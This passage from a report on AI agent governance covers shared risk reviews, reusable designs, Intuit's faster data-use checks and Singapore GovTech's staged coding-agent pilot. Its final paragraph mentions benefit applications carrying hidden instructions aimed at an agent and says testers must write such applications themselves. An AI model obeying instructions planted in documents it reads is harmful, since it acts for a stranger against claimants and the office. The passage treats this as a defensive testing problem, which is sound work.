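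The benefits office has one agent project, so it has time for a proper meeting. Bain's argument is also more about enforcing rules than choosing them. A platform can block every refusal that lacks a caseworker's name, but someone must first decide that refusals need a caseworker. Bain leaves such choices to people too. It wants the chief executive and the board to keep discussing how much risk to accept, and the business to work with its control functions on the remaining risks.

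### Shared rules, approved designs and small pilots

An organisation can hold fewer meetings if it reviews a design once and lets other teams reuse it. The benefits office's design, which separates reading from acting, could serve a housing office that also receives strangers' documents. The housing office would need a review only for what differs, such as a new tool. The drug company MSD applies a similar idea to bought software. By default, agents built into a vendor's product can work only within that product, so MSD can concentrate on the cases where an agent needs to work outside it.

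The best figure for the time this might save comes from Intuit, an American accounting software company. Sondag, in *Governance isn't the brake, it's the engine*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, describes how the company built its rules on data use into its data platform. Developers can now check whether they may use a dataset before they write any code. Sondag, who leads this work at Intuit, reports that reviews of low-risk cases became 80% faster.

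The article doesn't give the original review time or the number of cases. It is also about access to data, and rules for that are easier to write than rules for whether an agent should recommend refusals. The total saving could also be modest. Suppose reviewers spend one day on each of 80 low-risk projects and ten days on each of 20 high-risk ones. Cutting the time for low-risk reviews by 80% would reduce the total by 23%, from 280 days to 216. The main benefit would be 64 more days for the high-risk projects.

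Bain also recommends putting a risk specialist on each important project team, and having the independent risk staff set minimum requirements early instead of joining at the end with the power to veto the project. But a specialist who has spent six months helping to design an agent will find it harder to recommend stopping it, so someone else should chair the review.

Small pilots let an organisation learn before it commits. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, gave coding agents to its own developers first, starting in October 2025. According to IMDA, the developers could use the agents only on less critical systems, and the agents couldn't connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking agents to tools and data. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a list of approved connections. It is now extending access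 to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow.

GovTech changed the design in response to the first phase. Developers found the original set-up for approved connections too cumbersome, so GovTech simplified it. It also let agents run some commands in an isolated environment without approval, because constant requests were tiring the people who had to answer them. A design review would probably not have shown how much inconvenience developers would tolerate. The case study gives no figures for incidents or productivity.

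A pilot is much less useful for finding rare attacks. If one application in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, the benefits office would receive about 25 a year. Its 1,000-claim pilot would have less than a 10% chance of including even one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), so the testers have to write such applications themselves.
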